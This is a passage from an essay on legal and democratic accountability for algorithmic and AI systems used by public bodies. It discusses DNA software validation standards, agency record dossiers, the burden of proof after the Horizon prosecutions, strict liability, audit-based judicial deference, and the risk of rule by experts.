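In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) checked five public reports against everything laboratories "shall" do under ASB 018, a 2020 American standard for testing this software. All five reports concerned STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories use. The researchers read ambiguous requirements as leniently as possible. On that reading, all five reports could count as compliant, but the laboratories' work fell short of what the standard appears to be for.

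| What the standard aims for | What the reports describe |
|---|---|
| Testing the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate |
| Defining acceptable performance in advance | Laboratories called results "high" or "expected" without setting a threshold |
| Measuring accuracy on single-person samples and simple mixtures of two people | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person |
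| Restricting the software's use where it performs badly | No laboratory used the failures it found to exclude any type of DNA sample |

A wrong estimate of the number of contributors can change the likelihood ratio considerably. In a 2021 report from New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratory claimed that a trained analyst would notice when certain results looked wrong and correct them, but did not test this. Maryland's police laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected" after finding that it wrongly pointed away from true contributors in up to 16% of tests and towards non-contributors in up to 1.3%.

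Jin and colleagues blame much of this on the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can do both with very little testing. The standard also does not specify who must do the testing. A memo in Colorado's report suggests that the software's developer carried out part or all of the tests. A laboratory that did its own testing was hardly independent either, because it was judging a tool it wanted to use.

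The evidence is limited. The five reports are a small sample of the 100 or so that probably exist. Only Maryland claimed to have followed the standard, and three of the reports predate it. Jin and colleagues chose lenient readings to find out how little a laboratory could do and still comply. Two members of the team frequently testify as experts in cases involving such software, so they may have a professional interest in the debate. The study shows that compliance with this standard gives a court little reason for confidence, but it does not show that STRmix produced a wrong result in any trial.

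Courts have nevertheless relied on compliance. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had tested successfully. If a laboratory has validated its software for up to four contributors and a sample has five, a judge can see the problem without knowing statistics. The lack of restrictions is especially serious because a judge could have used them without a specialist's help.

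### Records and the burden of proof

A duty to keep records addresses the informing stage. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would cover the system's role, the origin of its data, its test results for different groups, every significant change, and the officials responsible. It would also record whether human reviewers ever use their discretion. If the benefits office had such a file, a councillor could use it to find out how often caseworkers overruled the system, without having to ask them.

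Fujitsu had Horizon's error records all along, which shows that keeping records is not enough. Defendants also need a right to see them and some assurance that nobody has altered them. Du and Chen's design requires senders to sign every message and links the messages so that later changes are detectable. If someone deletes evidence, the system reports the uncertainty instead of clearing that person. But the system cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel. If a manager tells caseworkers in person to stop opening letters, the log will show the unopened letters but not the reason.

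Shifting the burden of proof gives the party that controls the system a reason to produce such records. The human rights organisation JUSTICE supported admissibility requirements in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and argued that AI and deepfakes make them more important. The main objection is practical. The Ministry of Justice notes that prosecutors use computer evidence in many cases, including driving offences, and that section 69 could now cover every text message.

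The Ministry therefore suggests confining reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud detection, and leaving out what a device merely records. This distinction is hard to apply. Reform would cover the transcript of Hale's telephone call but not the recording, which seems right. But the Ministry would also leave out breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates its figure from a measurement.

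Much of the cost could be shared between cases. If a proper examination of an accounting system cost £200,000 and prosecutors relied on it in 700 cases, it would cost about £286 per case. A defendant would still need the error records for the relevant dates and branch, because a system that works well on average can fail at one branch. The DNA study also suggests that if prosecutors could meet the burden by producing a certificate of compliance, a weak standard would leave defendants little better off than under the presumption.

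### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, someone has to pay for harm caused by a product or activity even if they were not careless. Nissenbaum suggested it for some software. It suits cases with many hands, because an injured person does not have to find out which of a hundred programmers was careless. It also suits genuine responsibility gaps, because a city can compensate Hale even if nobody deserves blame.

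Strict liability can also make an organisation more careful about a system it does not understand but, like an auditor's liability, only if victims discover the harm. Suppose the city owes €2,000 for each wrongful refusal, and a check costing €50,000 a year would prevent 60 of them a year. The check would save €120,000 in compensation if every victim claimed, but only €12,000, less than the check costs, if one in ten did. Automatic notices telling people which figures the office used would therefore make strict liability much more effective.

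The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, so a wrongly refused benefit would usually fall outside it. Strict liability also solves only part of the accountability problem, because a public body can pay compensation with taxpayers' money without any official having to explain anything.

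### Deferring to an audited system

Judges have long had to oversee experts whose work they cannot follow. Caputo quotes US Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted when the court discussed an air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." That case, *Chevron*, established that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024.

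Caputo describes the underlying difficulty as a trap, in which governments need expertise to deal with complex problems but become harder for courts, legislatures and the public to oversee as they gain it. He identifies three earlier settlements in American law: the expert commissions that began with railway regulation in 1887, the general rules on agency procedure of 1946, and *Chevron*. His proposed fourth settlement would replace deference to an agency's expertise with deference to audits. A court would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had tested, documented and monitored its AI system under a defined regime and an independent party had verified this.

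A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. The agency would also have to update its dossier and notify the public whenever a new version materially changed the results. Caputo says his plan would fail if the cost of audits rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then be just another layer of paperwork.

The DNA study is a more immediate reason for caution, because a court that deferred to every audit meeting ASB 018 would have deferred to all five of those reports. Caputo's regime is stricter because it requires independent verification and disclosure of known weaknesses, but a vague standard could undermine those requirements too. Before deferring, a court should at least be able to see what result would have counted as a failure, who ran the tests, and where the system should not be used.

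Deference should also not extend to the facts of an individual case. An audit might correctly find that 98% of the benefits office's 40,000 decisions were right, which would still leave 800 wrong. The judge hearing Hale's appeal has her letter and does not need to presume anything about the figure in it. If the judge finds a wider fault, Caputo's discussion of remedies suggests a measured response. A court might order the office to fix the fault and reopen the refusals it affected, since cancelling every decision could leave thousands of people uncertain about their benefits.

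### Banning systems that nobody can inspect

Caputo argues that if a supplier keeps a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it, the system should not make decisions that affect people's rights. This is a modest demand, because the supplier could meet it by giving a court or the other side's experts confidential access. Engin and colleagues defend a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable machines become. Their argument is about who must answer for the exercise of public authority, so better software would not defeat it.

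A ban on every system whose workings nobody can fully explain would rule out the letter reader, even though people can easily check its results. It might also exclude DNA evidence that could clear an innocent suspect. A narrower rule would forbid an office from refusing a claim or accusing someone because of a result that the person has no practical way to challenge. Under that rule, the office could keep the letter reader if it showed claimants the figures it had used. It could use the fraud score to choose which claims to investigate, but not as a reason to refuse them.

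Neither version of the ban would necessarily have covered Horizon, because engineers could inspect its code and error records. The defendants' problem was that they had no access to either. A law aimed only at technically opaque AI would not prevent ordinary software from causing the same injustice.

### Rule by experts

Most of these remedies give specialists more influence, which some critics regard as a problem in itself. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that publishing technical details to make officials accountable mainly empowers the people who can interpret those details. Governments often hire these people from the companies that built the systems. They choose what to explain and what to simplify, and they may have to decide what counts as bias, although nobody elected them and existing forums may have no power to hold them accountable.

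Simpler explanations do not necessarily help. A popular kind states what would have changed the decision. Hale might learn that she would qualify if her income fell by €110 a month. This is correct for a recorded income of €810, but useless to someone who actually earns €310. Pamuk objects that people can act on such an explanation but cannot use it to examine the system. She wants governments to justify the system as a whole in terms the public can understand: why they set it up, what they designed it to achieve, and who gains and loses from it.

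Loi and Spielkamp share the worry about technocracy. They imagine a software company whose chief executive has better principles than the government and builds them into a public system without the government's knowledge. People might be better off, but they would no longer be governing themselves. Loi and Spielkamp still think that confidential audits can serve democracy if they are part of a chain of accountability. In such a chain, the law entitles auditors to ask questions and receive truthful answers, and public bodies such as courts can sanction both the audited organisation and the auditors. The public then has indirect control through the legislature that wrote the rules.

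This answers part of Pamuk's objection, because the experts inspect but do not make the final decision, and they can face consequences themselves. In the Horizon prosecutions, the courts could punish people, but no independent expert had examined the system for the courts. In the DNA cases, the laboratories had tested the software and judges could exclude its results, but the standard did not require anyone to define failure.

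Accountability can still fail when a public body, such as a council, has to decide whether to act on an expert's report. If the auditor describes a serious fault as a minor deviation, the council may not realise there is anything to sanction. Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that auditing systems in finance "often fail, sometimes spectacularly", and that auditors can become part of the problem of many hands. It would help to give a second auditor separate access and to require auditors to report their main findings as numbers that councillors can compare with limits the council has set.

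Pamuk's demand for public justification matters most in setting those limits. Suppose lowering the fraud threshold from 70 to 60 would catch 30 more frauds a year and flag 400 more honest claimants. Whether to make this change is not a technical question, just as the choice between definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute was not. If the supplier chooses the threshold and the council never discusses it, the supplier has made public policy, and even a flawless audit of the score would not make that decision democratic.
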